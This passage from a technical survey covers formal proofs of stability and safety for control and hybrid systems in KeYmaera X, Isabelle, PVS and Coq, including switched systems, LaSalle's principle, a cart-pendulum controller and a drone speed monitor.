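Tan and Platzer also proved an inverted pendulum stable under a standard controller that applies the torque k₁θ + k₂ω. The condition is k₁ > a and k₂ > −b, so the controller must overcome gravity without cancelling the friction.

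Another case study concerns a spinning rigid body, such as a tennis racket, which spins stably about two of its principal axes and tumbles about the intermediate one. The proof has to cover every spinning speed, so the desired states form a line. Tan and Platzer therefore generalised their formulas from points to sets, and proved stability about the two stable axes. While doing so, they found that a rule suggested in a remark in Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems* is unsound for unbounded sets.

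They also checked Lyapunov functions that Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate had generated automatically in 2020. That paper's list of conditions omitted V(0) = 0, though its method guaranteed it. One of its functions didn't work for the differential equation printed beside it, but did work for the version in earlier literature. I think the omission is a good reason to check the whole stability claim, since a tool that checked only the published conditions would have missed it.

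The arithmetic was less automatic than one would expect from the theory. The proof for that same example, which has six variables, needed substantial manual work, as did parts of a jet engine proof.

### Stable modes, unstable switching

Many controllers switch between several control laws, or modes. Proving each mode stable is not enough, as a textbook example shows that Tan and Platzer (2021), in *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs*, checked in KeYmaera X:

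- Mode A: x' = −x/8 − y, y' = 2x − y/8
- Mode B: x' = −x/8 − 2y, y' = x − y/8

In both modes the state spirals anticlockwise into the origin, along tall spirals in A and wide ones in B. From (1, 0), mode A reaches the vertical axis at (0, 1.23) after 1.11 units of time. If the system then switches to B, it reaches the horizontal axis at (−1.51, 0). If it switches at every axis, it finishes the first turn at (2.30, 0), and after ten turns it is about 4,000 times as far from the origin as it started. If it had stayed in A, it would have finished the first turn at (0.57, 0).

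One repair is to allow mode A only where xy ≤ 0 and mode B only where xy ≥ 0. Let V = x² + y². Its derivative is −V/4 + 2xy in A and −V/4 − 2xy in B, so it is at most −V/4 wherever each mode is allowed.

The other repair makes the system stay in each mode for at least 3 units of time. This proof uses 2x² + y² for A and x² + 2y² for B. Each function decays as e^(−t/4) in its own mode, and switching to the other mode's function at most doubles the value. Over 3 units of time, the decay multiplies the value by 0.47, which more than offsets the doubling.

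Switching can also stabilise a system. Baar and Schulte (2021), in *Notes on Recent Achievements in Proving Stability using KeYmaeraX*, switch between two frictionless spring oscillators, x' = y, y' = −x/4 and x' = y, y' = −9x/4. If the stiffer spring acts while the state moves away from x = 0 and the softer one acts while it returns, a state at (0, 3) goes to (2, 0) and then (0, −1). With the springs reversed, it goes to (6, 0) and then (0, −9).

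The derivative of x² + y² is zero on both axes, although their handwritten proof claims it is negative everywhere except at the origin. The system does converge, but the rule they use doesn't prove it, and KeYmaera X would not have accepted that step.

### Automating the switched proofs

A switched system is a hybrid program α that repeatedly chooses a mode and runs it. Lyapunov stability needs only [α] in place of the box above. The diamond in the convergence formula no longer works, because ⟨α⟩ requires only one good sequence of switches. In the unstable example, staying in A for ever is such a sequence. Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, therefore use a clock:

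∀ε>0 ∀δ>0 ∃T≥0 ∀x (‖x‖ < δ → [t := 0; α with t' = 1] (t ≥ T → ‖x‖ < ε)).

The proofs use loop invariants, as the car proof did. If one Lyapunov function works for every mode, the invariant for stability is that the function's value stays below a threshold. If each mode has its own function, switching must not raise the value, so V_q must be at most V_p whenever the controller may switch from mode p to mode q. KeYmaera X derives these conditions from the program. Their number can grow with the square of the number of modes, so deriving them by hand is error-prone.

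The implementation has about 2,700 lines and leaves the kernel unchanged. For some kinds of switching it also searches for the Lyapunov functions, whose correctness KeYmaera X then checks. Tan and colleagues tried it on ten small examples from the literature, with two or three variables:

| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stability and convergence both proved | 8 |
| Stability proved, convergence unfinished | 1 |
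| Neither proved | 1 |

The search found suitable Lyapunov functions for five of the ten. Seven of the eight complete successes took less than six seconds per property. In the unfinished case, stability alone took 257 seconds, because the prover had to approximate an exponential by a 15-term polynomial.

Larger designs still required manual work. For a cruise controller with six modes and 11 transitions, the external tool Stabhyli produced a Lyapunov function with a numerical error in the mode that matters near the equilibrium. Tan and colleagues removed the terms with tiny coefficients and checked the result exactly. They also had to design the loop invariants by hand.

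### A tutorial for control engineers

A finished KeYmaera X proof is hard for an engineer to read. Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues (2024) break down Tan and Platzer's proof for readers who know Lyapunov's method but not logic. They presented the paper, *How Deduction Systems Can Help You To Verify Stability Properties*, at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Milan.

They draw the proof as a tree and explain each "cut", an intermediate claim that the user supplies, proves and then uses. For example, one cut asserts that the threshold k exists. They also collect the conditions on the constants in one place, so that an engineer can change the controller and rerun the proof.

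Their example is a pendulum with θ' = ω and ω' = dθ + bω, where d and b are negative. Up to a constant factor, their Lyapunov function is

V = −(d + bp)θ² + 2pθω + ω², with V' = 2pdθ² + 2(p + b)ω².

Any p between 0 and −b works. With d = b = −1, the system is the damped oscillator, and p = 1/2 gives twice the function that Tan and Platzer use.

The physics has a sign error, though. Gleirscher and colleagues intend to model an inverted pendulum, with θ measured from the upright position, so gravity should contribute +(g/l)·sin θ. Their model has −(g/l)·sin θ, which is right for a hanging pendulum. Suppose g/l is 10 and the controller contributes −θ. Near the equilibrium, their model has d = −11 and is stable, but with the sign corrected, d is +9 and the pendulum falls over. The proof is valid for the equations as written, so no prover could have detected the error.

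### Limits of the approach

The tutorial replaces sin θ by θ and cos θ by 1 − θ²/2, because quantifier elimination works on polynomials. dL can be extended with sines, cosines and exponentials, and its completeness theorem for invariants still holds, but the remaining arithmetic is then undecidable in general. Tan and Platzer give a Lyapunov function for the pendulum with the true sine, but someone would have to prove the function's conditions by other means.

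Solutions that blow up in finite time also need care, because a box formula covers only the times at which a solution exists. This does not affect stability for a single differential equation, since bounded solutions exist for all time, but it can hide a failure in a switched system. Tan and Platzer's example starts at x = 0 and follows x' = 1 for one unit of time, then x' = x² for another. x reaches 1 after the first unit and goes to infinity as the total time approaches 2. No run reaches time 2, so the claim "x = 0 from time 2 onwards" is vacuously true in dL.

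A run can also get stuck at the border between two modes if the model's regions don't overlap properly. Tan and Platzer give conditions that exclude this, and quantifier elimination can check them. Tan and colleagues call their convergence property *pre*-attractivity because it doesn't guarantee that solutions exist for all time, which must be proved separately.

In a general proof assistant, Lyapunov's theorem can be one statement about every dimension n and every suitable f and V. The quantifiers of dL range only over real numbers, so Tan and Platzer's rules are patterns, and KeYmaera X builds a new proof for each system. It can't prove once for all continuous functions that a minimum exists on the sphere, because quantifier elimination needs a specific polynomial.

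Baar and Schulte point out that KeYmaera X has no vectors or matrices, so users must write x' = Ax one component at a time. With two variables, the four entries of A can be symbols, so one theorem can cover all such systems. But users can't state a single theorem for an arbitrary number of variables. dL also can't express the claim that every asymptotically stable system of some general class has a Lyapunov function, because it can quantify over the coefficients of a polynomial of fixed degree but not over all functions.

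## Hybrid systems inside Isabelle and PVS

Proving general theorems about hybrid systems in a proof assistant requires a theory of differential equations formalized in that assistant. Fabian Immler and Johannes Hölzl published one for Isabelle in 2012. Since then, several groups have rebuilt dL's way of reasoning in Isabelle, Coq and PVS, for which NASA maintains a large library.

### Differential equations in Isabelle

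Immler and Hölzl's library is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed online collection of Isabelle developments. *Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2026) contains its current definitions and theorems. The library starts from the Picard–Lindelöf theorem on local existence.

Immler defines the *maximal existence interval* of a starting state x₀ as the union of the time intervals on which solutions from x₀ exist. Any two of these solutions agree whenever both exist, so together they form one function, the *flow* φ(t, x₀), which gives the system's state at time t. The function f in x' = f(x) must be locally Lipschitz on an open set, but it need not be a polynomial.

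For x' = 1 + x² starting from x = 0, the maximal existence interval runs from −π/2 to π/2. Isabelle functions must have a value everywhere, so Immler's definition sets the flow to 0 outside this interval. At time 2 the flow is 0, although the solution has gone to infinity. Theorems about the flow normally include the hypothesis that t lies in the existence interval. Someone who omits it from a safety claim can prove that x has returned to a safe value.

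The library also bounds how far apart two solutions can drift. If f has Lipschitz constant K on a set that contains both solutions, then

‖φ(t, x) − φ(t, y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ · e^((K+1)|t|).

For the damped oscillator, the gap between two solutions never grows, because their difference is also a solution and V = x² + v² never increases along solutions. The general bound, with K about 1.62, allows the gap to grow by a factor of more than 200 billion after 10 units of time. This bound shows that the state at any fixed time depends continuously on the starting state. Stability needs one δ that works for all time, so it takes a separate argument, such as one using a Lyapunov function.

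Immler also wrote a numerical solver and verified its algorithms in Isabelle. It computes sets that are certain to contain the solution, using Runge–Kutta steps and affine arithmetic, a refinement of interval arithmetic that tracks how errors depend on one another. When a set gets too large, the solver can split it. One example is the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables. Its nearby solutions separate so quickly that rounding errors soon spoil an ordinary simulation. Immler's correctness proof covers every run of the solver, whereas Qian and Platzer's checkers must examine each enclosure that an untrusted tool produces.

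### Formulas as data or as functions

There are two main ways to put a logic such as dL into a proof assistant. In a *deep embedding*, a formula such as x² + y² ≤ c² is represented as data, in a tree with ≤ at the top and the two sides below it. A separate function determines whether the formula is true in a given state. Users can then prove theorems about the syntax, for example that a substitution procedure never turns a valid formula into an invalid one.

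A *shallow embedding* represents a formula as a function from states to "true" or "false", rather than as a syntax tree. A program is a function from each state to the set of states in which it can end. Users can write sines, matrices or anything else already defined in the proof assistant, and its existing proof tools work on the result.

Some rules require that an expression not depend on x. In a deep embedding, a short program can check this by searching the expression's syntax tree for x, whereas a shallow embedding requires a proof that changing x never changes the expression's value. The shallow version is more accurate because it accepts expressions such as 0·x, which the syntactic search rejects even though their value does not depend on x.

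### Checking dL itself

In *Formally verified differential dynamic logic* (2017), Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues used a deep embedding because they wanted to verify the logic and eventually produce a verified kernel for KeYmaera X. They formalized the logic twice, largely independently, in 14,614 lines of Isabelle and in Coq with 9,364 lines of specifications and 16,406 lines of proofs.

The work exposed a bug in KeYmaera X. In dL, each variable x comes with a second variable x', which holds its rate of change. The formula [x := x'] x = x' is always true, since it gives x the value of x' and then compares the two. KeYmaera X could rename x to y and obtain [y := x'] y = y', which is false whenever x' and y' differ. The renaming code did not check for x'. No existing code in KeYmaera X depended on the bug, and one extra condition fixed it. Renaming was the only part of the KeYmaera X core without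 a proof on paper.

The two versions differ because Coquelicot, the analysis library that Bohrer and colleagues used in Coq, lacked the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. Their Coq version therefore proves only half of the differential ghost axiom, which says that if a claim holds for a system, it still holds after adding the ghost. The earlier proof that W > 0 for the oscillator needs the other half, which goes from the enlarged system back to the original one. That step requires the ghost's equation to have a solution, and in Isabelle the existence theorem came from Immler's library.

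Each verified checker has a larger trusted base than KeYmaera X's kernel of 1,700 lines, because it includes Isabelle's core of 8,913 lines or Coq's kernel of 16,538. Bohrer and colleagues admit they can't say which route is more likely to give a correct prover. Their better argument for placing more trust in dL proofs is that a mistake in the logic would now have to go unnoticed in several independent systems.

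These proof checkers could not replace KeYmaera X. The examples were small, such as a proof that a car with nonnegative initial speed and nonnegative acceleration never reaches a negative speed. The checkers did not support arithmetic, so users had to prove arithmetic facts separately in Isabelle or Coq.

### Blood sugar in IsaVODEs

The main shallow embedding in Isabelle grew out of Huerta y Munive and Struth's *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019). In *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Foster, Huerta y Munive and Struth added simpler rules for proving programs correct and for deriving them from specifications. Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues turned this work into a tool called IsaVODEs in *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024).

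Their running example is a machine that controls a patient's blood glucose g:

ctrl ≡ if g ≤ g_m then g := g_M else skip

dyn ≡ {g' = −g}

blood_sugar ≡ (ctrl; dyn)*

The machine gives a dose if g is at or below the warning level g_m, and the dose raises g to g_M at once. Between doses, g decays exponentially. The claim is that g ≥ 0 always holds if it holds at the start. (The paper calls the dose insulin, which would lower g. The model makes sense only if the dose is glucose.)

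**State.** The user declares the constants g_m and g_M, the assumptions g_m > 0 and g_M > g_m, and the variable g. Isabelle represents g as a pair of functions, one to read its value from the state and one to write a new value. These functions obey three laws: reading after writing gives the value just written, a second write replaces the first, and writing back the current value changes nothing. The state has no other requirements, so it can contain any other data.

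A program α maps each state to a set of states. The assignment g := g_M gives a set with one member, and the differential equation gives the set of all states that its solutions reach. [α]Q means that every state in the set satisfies Q. dL's axioms for assignments, tests, choices and sequences then follow as short theorems, which Isabelle's simplifier applies automatically. For the loop, the user supplies the invariant g ≥ 0, and the remaining task is to show that one round preserves it.

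To reason with the flow, the user proposes the solution g·e^(−t) or gets it from Wolfram Engine or the open-source SageMath. Isabelle then checks that it satisfies the equation and that no other solution exists. The uniqueness proof needs a Lipschitz condition, and users used to have to find a constant by hand to establish it. Huerta y Munive and colleagues proved in general that every continuously differentiable function meets the condition locally, and they wrote a tactic that applies this result to linear equations. KeYmaera X doesn't need a uniqueness check because its syntax allows only equations with unique solutions.

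**Verification condition.** After the dose or the decision to do nothing, g·e^(−t) ≥ 0 must hold for every t ≥ 0. Since e^(−t) is positive, this reduces to g ≥ 0 at the start of the decay. Two statements remain, each for a state with g ≥ 0:

- If g ≤ g_m, then g_M ≥ 0.
- If g > g_m, then g ≥ 0.

**Arithmetic.** Both statements follow from the assumptions on g_m and g_M.

A proof without the solution is also possible, but ordinary differential induction fails because the derivative of g is −g, which is negative whenever g is positive. Huerta y Munive and colleagues instead use a Darboux rule, under which e ≥ 0 stays true if the derivative of e is at least c·e for some constant c. Here c = −1 works. They derive this rule from differential ghosts, which they also prove sound in Isabelle.

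The theorem is weaker than a patient would want, because the model doesn't limit the time between runs of the controller and g can get arbitrarily close to 0. Adding a clock, as in the braking car, fixes this. If the controller runs at least every T units of time and g starts at or above g_m·e^(−T), then g never falls below that level. With T = 0.5, the lower limit is about 61% of the warning level g_m. One can state this bound directly in Isabelle because e^(−T) is an ordinary number there.

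### Aircraft and boats

Sines and cosines are equally easy to write. In another example from Huerta y Munive and colleagues, an aircraft avoids an intruder at the same altitude. The coordinates (x, y) give the intruder's position relative to the aircraft, θ is its heading, v_o and v_i are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, and ω is the rate at which the aircraft turns:

x' = v_i cos θ − v_o + ωy,  y' = v_i sin θ − ωx,  θ' = −ω.

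The controller may fly straight, with ω = 0, if

v_i sin θ · x − (v_i cos θ − v_o) · y > v_o + v_i.

While the aircraft flies straight, θ is constant and the left side has the derivative

v_i sin θ · (v_i cos θ − v_o) − (v_i cos θ − v_o) · v_i sin θ = 0,

so the condition stays true. In a collision x and y would both be 0, which would make the left side 0 and the condition false. A similar condition permits turning with ω = 1, and its proof uses the fact that cos θ ≤ 1. An automated solver finds the proof, and Isabelle then reconstructs it from theorems in its own library.

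The final theorem establishes only that x² + y² > 0, meaning that the two aircraft are never at exactly the same point, but the proof implies that they are always more than 1 unit apart. While the aircraft flies straight, this follows because the left side of the condition is at most the distance between the aircraft times their relative speed, and the relative speed is at most v_o + v_i. The turning condition gives the same bound.

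The theorem covers the starting state in which the aircraft are half a unit apart, but it is vacuous there. Neither condition can hold at that distance, and the controller's tests discard every run in which time passes.

A general proof assistant also allows richer states than KeYmaera X, where every variable is a real number. Huerta y Munive and colleagues model an autonomous boat whose position, velocity and acceleration are vectors, so the equations can be written p' = v and v' = a. The same state contains a list of waypoints and a set of obstacle positions.

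IsaVODEs has a rule that a variable keeps its value during the motion if it doesn't appear in the differential equation. For example, users can prove without any calculation that a fact about a boat's requested speed remains true while the boat moves. In a large model, this lets users verify one component without going through the variables of all the others.

### Benchmarks and the arithmetic problem

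Huerta y Munive and colleagues tried IsaVODEs on 66 problems from a 2022 competition for hybrid-system provers. Five are ordinary programs, 32 involve only continuous motion and 29 are hybrid. Some come from tutorials on dL and three from the European Train Control System.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved entirely in Isabelle | 58 |
| Proved except for arithmetic left to outside algebra systems | 4 |
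| No proof found | 2 |
| Needs a more general Darboux rule or another method | 2 |

They describe this as similar to the results of the leading specialised tools on the same problems. Supplying a solution was enough for 38 of the 58 complete proofs. Of the other 20, three used Isabelle's analysis library directly, and 17 used differential induction and related methods. A single tactic call solved 48 problems. The shortest proofs average about eight lines, with a median of three and a maximum of 98, but these counts leave out extra lemmas about real numbers.

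Some of the problems are easier than they look. One asks for a proof that

H = x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂² + 1

never exceeds its initial bound along a complicated pair of equations. The exact solution involves integrals of nested square roots. But x₁' is the derivative of H with respect to x₂, and x₂' is minus the derivative of H with respect to x₁, so the two contributions to H' cancel. IsaVODEs proves the claim in one line because it only has to differentiate and simplify.

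The left-over lemmas about real numbers are the main weakness. Of the 62 problems that Huerta y Munive and colleagues solved at least partly, 23 required separate facts of real arithmetic. Their rocket example shows how much work one such fact can take. In this deliberately crude model, the rocket starts with m₀ units of fuel, burns k units per unit of time and accelerates at a rate equal to the fuel left. To bound its altitude, they need

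−kt³/6 + m₀t²/2 ≤ 2m₀³/(3k²) for all t ≥ 0.

Their Isabelle proof takes about 40 lines. It shows that the left side increases until t = 2m₀/k and decreases afterwards. Real quantifier elimination can decide the inequality without any such analysis. There is also a short proof by hand, since the right side minus the left side equals

(kt − 2m₀)²(kt + m₀)/(6k²),

which is never negative when k, m₀ and t are not. A solver that supplied this identity would make the Isabelle proof very short, and nobody would have to trust the solver.

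Isabelle users have tools that search for such proofs, but they lack a fast, verified procedure to do what Mathematica does in KeYmaera X. They can prove a hard inequality by hand or assume it. If they assume it, the trusted base again includes whatever convinced them that it is true. Huerta y Munive and colleagues want to connect Isabelle to outside decision procedures so that Isabelle checks the reasoning, but they leave this to future work.

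The ghost rule in IsaVODEs is also less general than dL's in one respect. It can add several variables at once, but the coefficients in their equations must be constants, whereas dL lets the coefficients depend on the existing variables.

### Plaidypvs

*Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) presents Plaidypvs, a tool that mixes the two kinds of embedding. It represents hybrid programs as data, and the expressions and conditions inside them as functions. The tool can therefore go through a program piece by piece, for example to find the variables it may change, and users can still use any real-valued function that PVS has. The NASA library for PVS contains over 38,000 proved lemmas, including many about trigonometric functions.

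PVS lacked much of the necessary theory, so Slagel and colleagues first had to prove the multivariable chain rule and the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. They then proved each rule of dL as a lemma and wrote a PVS command to apply each one. A user works through a proof in much the same steps as in KeYmaera X, but each step uses a proved lemma instead of an axiom. Slagel and colleagues' ghost rule allows coefficients that depend on the existing variables, and their rule for differential invariants covers combinations of inequalities that Bohrer and colleagues had left for users to derive.

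One example is an aircraft that turns along a quarter circle and then flies straight:

((?x > 0; {x' = −y, y' = x & x ≥ 0}) ∪ (?x ≤ 0; {x' = −c, y' = 0}))*

The aircraft starts at (c, 0). The claim is that it stays on the circle x² + y² = c² while x > 0 and on the line y = c afterwards. During the turn, the derivative of x² + y² is 2x·(−y) + 2y·x = 0, so the radius doesn't change. The loop invariant also includes y ≥ 0, so y = c and not −c when x reaches 0.

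KeYmaera X could prove this much. Slagel and colleagues also compare the program with a second one, which describes the turn by a heading θ, with x' = −c·sin θ and y' = c·cos θ. They prove that, from the right starting states, both programs can reach the same positions, so any claim that doesn't mention θ holds after every run of one program exactly when it holds after every run of the other. An engineer can then prove such a claim for the polynomial version and apply the result to the version with sines and cosines.

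A theorem of this kind covers infinitely many safety claims. PVS users can also write a program with an unspecified number of variables, for example to model an unknown but finite number of aircraft, and prove a single theorem that holds for any such number.

Plaidypvs handles uniqueness of solutions differently from the other tools. In IsaVODEs, a user must prove uniqueness before using a flow. Slagel and colleagues instead include it in Plaidypvs's definition of a run, so a run can follow a solution only if that solution is unique. This is harmless for ordinary models, but when an equation has several solutions, the definition can exclude some of its runs, and safety claims about those runs are then vacuously true.

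Slagel and colleagues give worked examples but no benchmark scores, so it is hard to compare the automation of Plaidypvs with that of IsaVODEs. They list several gaps in Plaidypvs. It can find linear and quadratic solutions by itself, but users have to supply any others. It can't yet carry out every substitution automatically when a formula contains another program. It also doesn't yet have tactics for proving that a system eventually reaches a goal.

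Arithmetic is a bottleneck here too. PVS users can call MetiTarski, an automated prover for inequalities with functions such as sine and exponential. Plaidypvs treats it as an outside oracle, so a proof that uses it depends on MetiTarski being correct, much as a KeYmaera X proof depends on Mathematica.

### Control theory and stability in Isabelle

General libraries also make it possible to prove theorems of control theory itself. In *Towards formal proofs of feedback control theory* (2017), Omar Jasim and Sandor Veres used Isabelle to prove the small-gain theorem, a stability criterion for feedback loops. Doll and Shames have since proved it in Lean. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) cites the 2017 paper. *Verification Framework for Control System Functionality of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020) uses Isabelle for drones and gives the tool's large mathematical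 library as a main reason for choosing it.

Some Isabelle work concerns the long-term behaviour of differential equations. Immler and Yong Kiam Tan proved the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem in 2020. In the theorem's simplest form, a solution in the plane that stays in a closed, bounded region without equilibria must approach a repeating cycle. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) analyses the standard equations for an epidemic, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered.

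Immler's 2026 document has chapters on flows and linear equations but none on Lyapunov's stability theorem. Isabelle is well suited to proving the theorem in general, since its analysis library already includes the theorem that a continuous function V has a minimum on a sphere. To apply Lyapunov's theorem to a particular machine, an engineer would still have to prove that V is positive and V' is nonpositive. KeYmaera X currently has stronger tools for doing this with polynomials in many variables.

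## The inverted pendulum and LaSalle's principle in Coq

In 2017 Cyril Cohen and Damien Rouhling, at the French research institute Inria, proved LaSalle's principle in Coq. A year later Rouhling used it to check a published controller that swings a pendulum upright by moving a cart. The principle also completes the first section's unfinished proof, with V = x² + v², that the damped oscillator converges.

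### LaSalle's principle

Joseph LaSalle's theorem of 1960 applies to a differential equation x' = f(x) and a compact set K that is invariant, meaning that solutions starting in K stay in K. Let V be a function on K that never increases along solutions, and let E be the set of states in K where V' = 0. Then every solution starting in K approaches the largest invariant set inside E, in the sense that its distance from that set tends to zero.

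The proof uses the limit set of a solution y. A state p belongs to this set if y comes arbitrarily close to p at arbitrarily late times. For example, if y settles into a repeating cycle, its limit set is the whole cycle.

1. V is continuous on the compact set K, so it is bounded there. Since V never increases along y, V(y(t)) converges to some number c.
2. If p is in the limit set, y gets close to p at a sequence of later and later times. V is continuous, so V(p) = c. V is therefore constant on the limit set.
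3. The limit set is invariant. Start a second solution at p and run it for a time s. Solutions depend continuously on their starting states, so the second solution ends close to where y is s units after each of its visits to p. Its final state is therefore also in the limit set.
4. The solution from p stays in the limit set, where V is constant, so V' = 0 at p. The limit set therefore lies inside E.
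5. Suppose y did not approach its limit set. Then at arbitrarily late times y would be at least some distance ε from it. Because K is compact, those states would accumulate somewhere in K, at a limit point that is not in the limit set, which is a contradiction.

Cohen and Rouhling (2017), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle's Invariance Principle*, noticed that this argument proves a stronger result than LaSalle claimed, because solutions approach the union of all the limit sets, which can be smaller than the largest invariant set in E. Cohen and Rouhling also dropped LaSalle's assumption of an equilibrium at the origin and allowed infinite-dimensional state spaces. Doll and Shames's Lean library has its own version of the principle.

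### Finishing the oscillator

For x' = v, v' = −x − v, the function V = x² + v² has the derivative −2v². The disc K given by V ≤ r² is compact, and it is invariant because V never increases. E is the part of the line v = 0 inside K.

If a solution stays on that line, v is zero at all times, so v' is zero too, and the second equation gives x = 0. The only invariant set inside E is therefore the origin, and every solution that starts in the disc converges to it. Since r can be any positive number, this covers every starting state.

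This proof needs no cross term xv, but unlike the earlier one with W = x² + xv + v², it gives no rate of convergence.

### Swinging up a pendulum on a cart

The pendulum is a pole of length l with a mass m at its end, on a cart of mass M. Let x be the cart's position and θ the pole's angle from upright. The controller pushes the cart with a force u, and nothing pushes the pole directly:

x'' = (u + m sin θ (lθ'² − g cos θ)) / (M + m sin²θ),  θ'' = (g sin θ − x'' cos θ) / l.

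Rogelio Lozano, Isabelle Fantoni and Dan Block published a controller for this system in 2000. Rouhling (2018), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function*, formalised their proof. The idea is to control the energy

E = ½(M + m)x'² + ml x'θ' cos θ + ½ml²θ'² + mgl(cos θ − 1),

which is zero when everything is at rest with the pole upright, and −2mgl when the pole hangs at rest. (From here on, E means this energy.) The force changes the energy at the rate x'u. The Lyapunov function penalises energy that differs from zero, and also any speed or displacement of the cart:

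V = ½k_E E² + ½k_v x'² + ½k_x x².

Its derivative is x'·(k_E E u + k_v x'' + k_x x). Lozano and his co-authors choose u so that the bracket equals −k_d x', which gives V' = −k_d x'². Solving for the force gives

u = (k_v m sin θ (g cos θ − lθ'²) − (M + m sin²θ)(k_x x + k_d x')) / (k_v + (M + m sin²θ) k_E E).

As with the oscillator, V' vanishes on a large set (all states in which the cart is still), so the proof needs LaSalle's principle.

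The formula for u is undefined if its denominator is zero. Keeping |E| below k_v/(k_E(M + m)) prevents this, and keeping |E| below 2mgl excludes the hanging position. Let b be the smaller of these two bounds. If V stays below B = ½k_E b², then |E| stays below b, so Rouhling defines K by V ≤ k₀ for some k₀ < B.

He uses cos θ and sin θ as two separate coordinates, which makes the state a point in five dimensions. If θ itself were a coordinate, K would be unbounded, because adding a full turn to the angle does not change V. With the two coordinates, he needs an extra invariant, that their squares add up to 1.

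Suppose M = m = 1 kg, l = 1 m and g = 9.8 m/s². If k_v is at least 39.2 times k_E, the theorem covers every motionless start with the cart at x = 0, except the one where the pole hangs straight down. The controller applies no force in that position, so the pole stays there until something nudges it.

### Where the pendulum ends up

The theorem's conclusion is that x and x' tend to zero and that the pole approaches the motion

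½ml²θ'² = mgl(1 − cos θ).

A pole moving this way has exactly enough energy to reach the top, and it takes infinitely long to get there. Control theorists call this path a homoclinic orbit, because it leaves an equilibrium and returns to the same one.

Rouhling describes the controller's purpose as making the upright position a stable equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show this, and the upright position is not Lyapunov stable under this controller. On the orbit, the controller's force holds the cart still while the pole swings freely. A pole that starts on the orbit just past the top falls all the way round, however close to the top it starts. Other solutions in K repeatedly come arbitrarily close to upright rest, but they may fall in between. Keeping the pole up requires a second controller to catch it near the top.

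### Mistakes in the published proof

The published theorem is true, but Rouhling found several mistakes in its proof. The simplest is a missing factor k_E in the bound B. Without it, K is too large whenever k_E is less than 1, and can include states where the denominator of u is zero.

A more serious mistake is a circular argument. To prove that solutions stay in K, Lozano and his co-authors say that V never increases. But the formula V' = −k_d x'² holds only where the force is defined, and they can be sure it is defined only if the solution stays in K.

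Rouhling avoids the circularity by using the gap between k₀ and B. Suppose V reaches B, and let s be the first time it does. Before s, V is below B, so the force is defined and V' = −k_d x'² ≤ 0. By the mean value theorem, V at time s is at most its starting value, which is at most k₀ and therefore less than B. This contradicts the choice of s.

Lozano and his co-authors also repeatedly make the invalid assumption that if a quantity is zero at some time, its derivative is zero then too. Differentiating both sides of an equation is valid when the equation holds throughout an interval of time, not just at a single moment. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that the oscillator stops for ever at the end of a swing, where v = 0 but v' = −1.

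These errors occur in the last part of the proof, which must show that E = 0 on the limit sets. Rouhling found a shorter argument. On a limit set the cart never moves, so x and E are constant, and the condition V' = 0 throughout the motion leads to k_E E u + k_x x = 0. If E is zero, then x is zero as well and the proof is finished. If E is not zero, then u is constant. Since the cart doesn't accelerate, u also equals m sin θ (g cos θ − lθ'²). Using the constant energy to eliminate θ' gives

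u/m = sin θ (3g cos θ − 2g − 2E/(ml)).

With u and E constant, only finitely many angles satisfy this equation. The angle changes continuously, so it can't jump between them, and the pole must be still. It is then either upright, where E = 0, or hanging, which K excludes. Rouhling uses a slightly longer argument with derivatives to get the finite list of angles. The original paper tried to prove that u is zero, which is unnecessary.

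### What the proof assumed

Step 3 of LaSalle's proof relies on facts about solutions that Cohen and Rouhling did not prove. They assume a function sol(p, t) that gives the state at time t of the solution starting at p, with three properties:

- sol(p, 0) = p.
- A function y that starts in K is a solution exactly when it equals sol(y(0), ·).
- For each fixed t, sol(p, t) depends continuously on p in K.

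The second property combines existence and uniqueness. Functions in their library take every real number as input, so in the 2017 version this property requires solutions to obey the equation at negative times too. This rules out some stable systems, such as x' = −x³. Its solution from x = 1 is 1/√(1 + 2t), which converges to 0 but exists only for t > −½. No function sol can meet the assumption for this equation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

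Ignoring negative times doesn't work either, because the values there would be arbitrary. Infinitely many functions would then count as solutions from the same starting state, violating uniqueness. In 2018 Rouhling defined the values at negative times by the rule y(−t) = 2y(0) − y(t), which reflects the solution through its starting point and keeps it differentiable at zero. The change added about 50 lines to the proof that a solution restarted from one of its later states follows the same path.

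For the pendulum, Rouhling again assumed existence, uniqueness and continuity. These assumptions are reasonable because the equations are smooth on K, but the checked theorem still depends on them.

### Sampled controllers in VeriDrone

The cart's controller also recalculates its force at every instant, which no computer can do. A sampled controller measures the state at intervals and holds its output in between, which can make a stable system unstable. Take x' = u with u = −5x. With continuous control, x decays as e^(−5t). If the controller updates u only every half second, each interval multiplies x by 1 − 5·0.5 = −1.5, so x alternates in sign and grows in magnitude.

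In the VeriDrone project, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, worked on sampled controllers in Coq. *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems*, by Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues, describes a monitor that keeps a quadcopter below a maximum speed. Unverified software proposes an acceleration p. The monitor accepts p if v + pΔ is at most the maximum, where v is the current speed and Δ is the longest time until the monitor runs again. Otherwise it sets the acceleration to zero. With a limit of 10 m/s and Δ = 0.1 s, a quadcopter at 9.8 m/s may accelerate at 1.5 m/s² but not at 3 m/s².

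VeriDrone uses temporal logic, whose formulas describe whole executions of a system. The claim is that if every step follows the monitor's rules, then □(v ≤ maximum), where □ means "always". The model includes a timer τ that counts down to the next time the monitor runs. One suitable invariant is that both v and v + aτ are at most the maximum, where a is the current acceleration. Between the monitor's runs, v + aτ doesn't change, because v grows at the rate a while τ falls at the rate 1. When the monitor runs, its test ensures that the invariant still holds.

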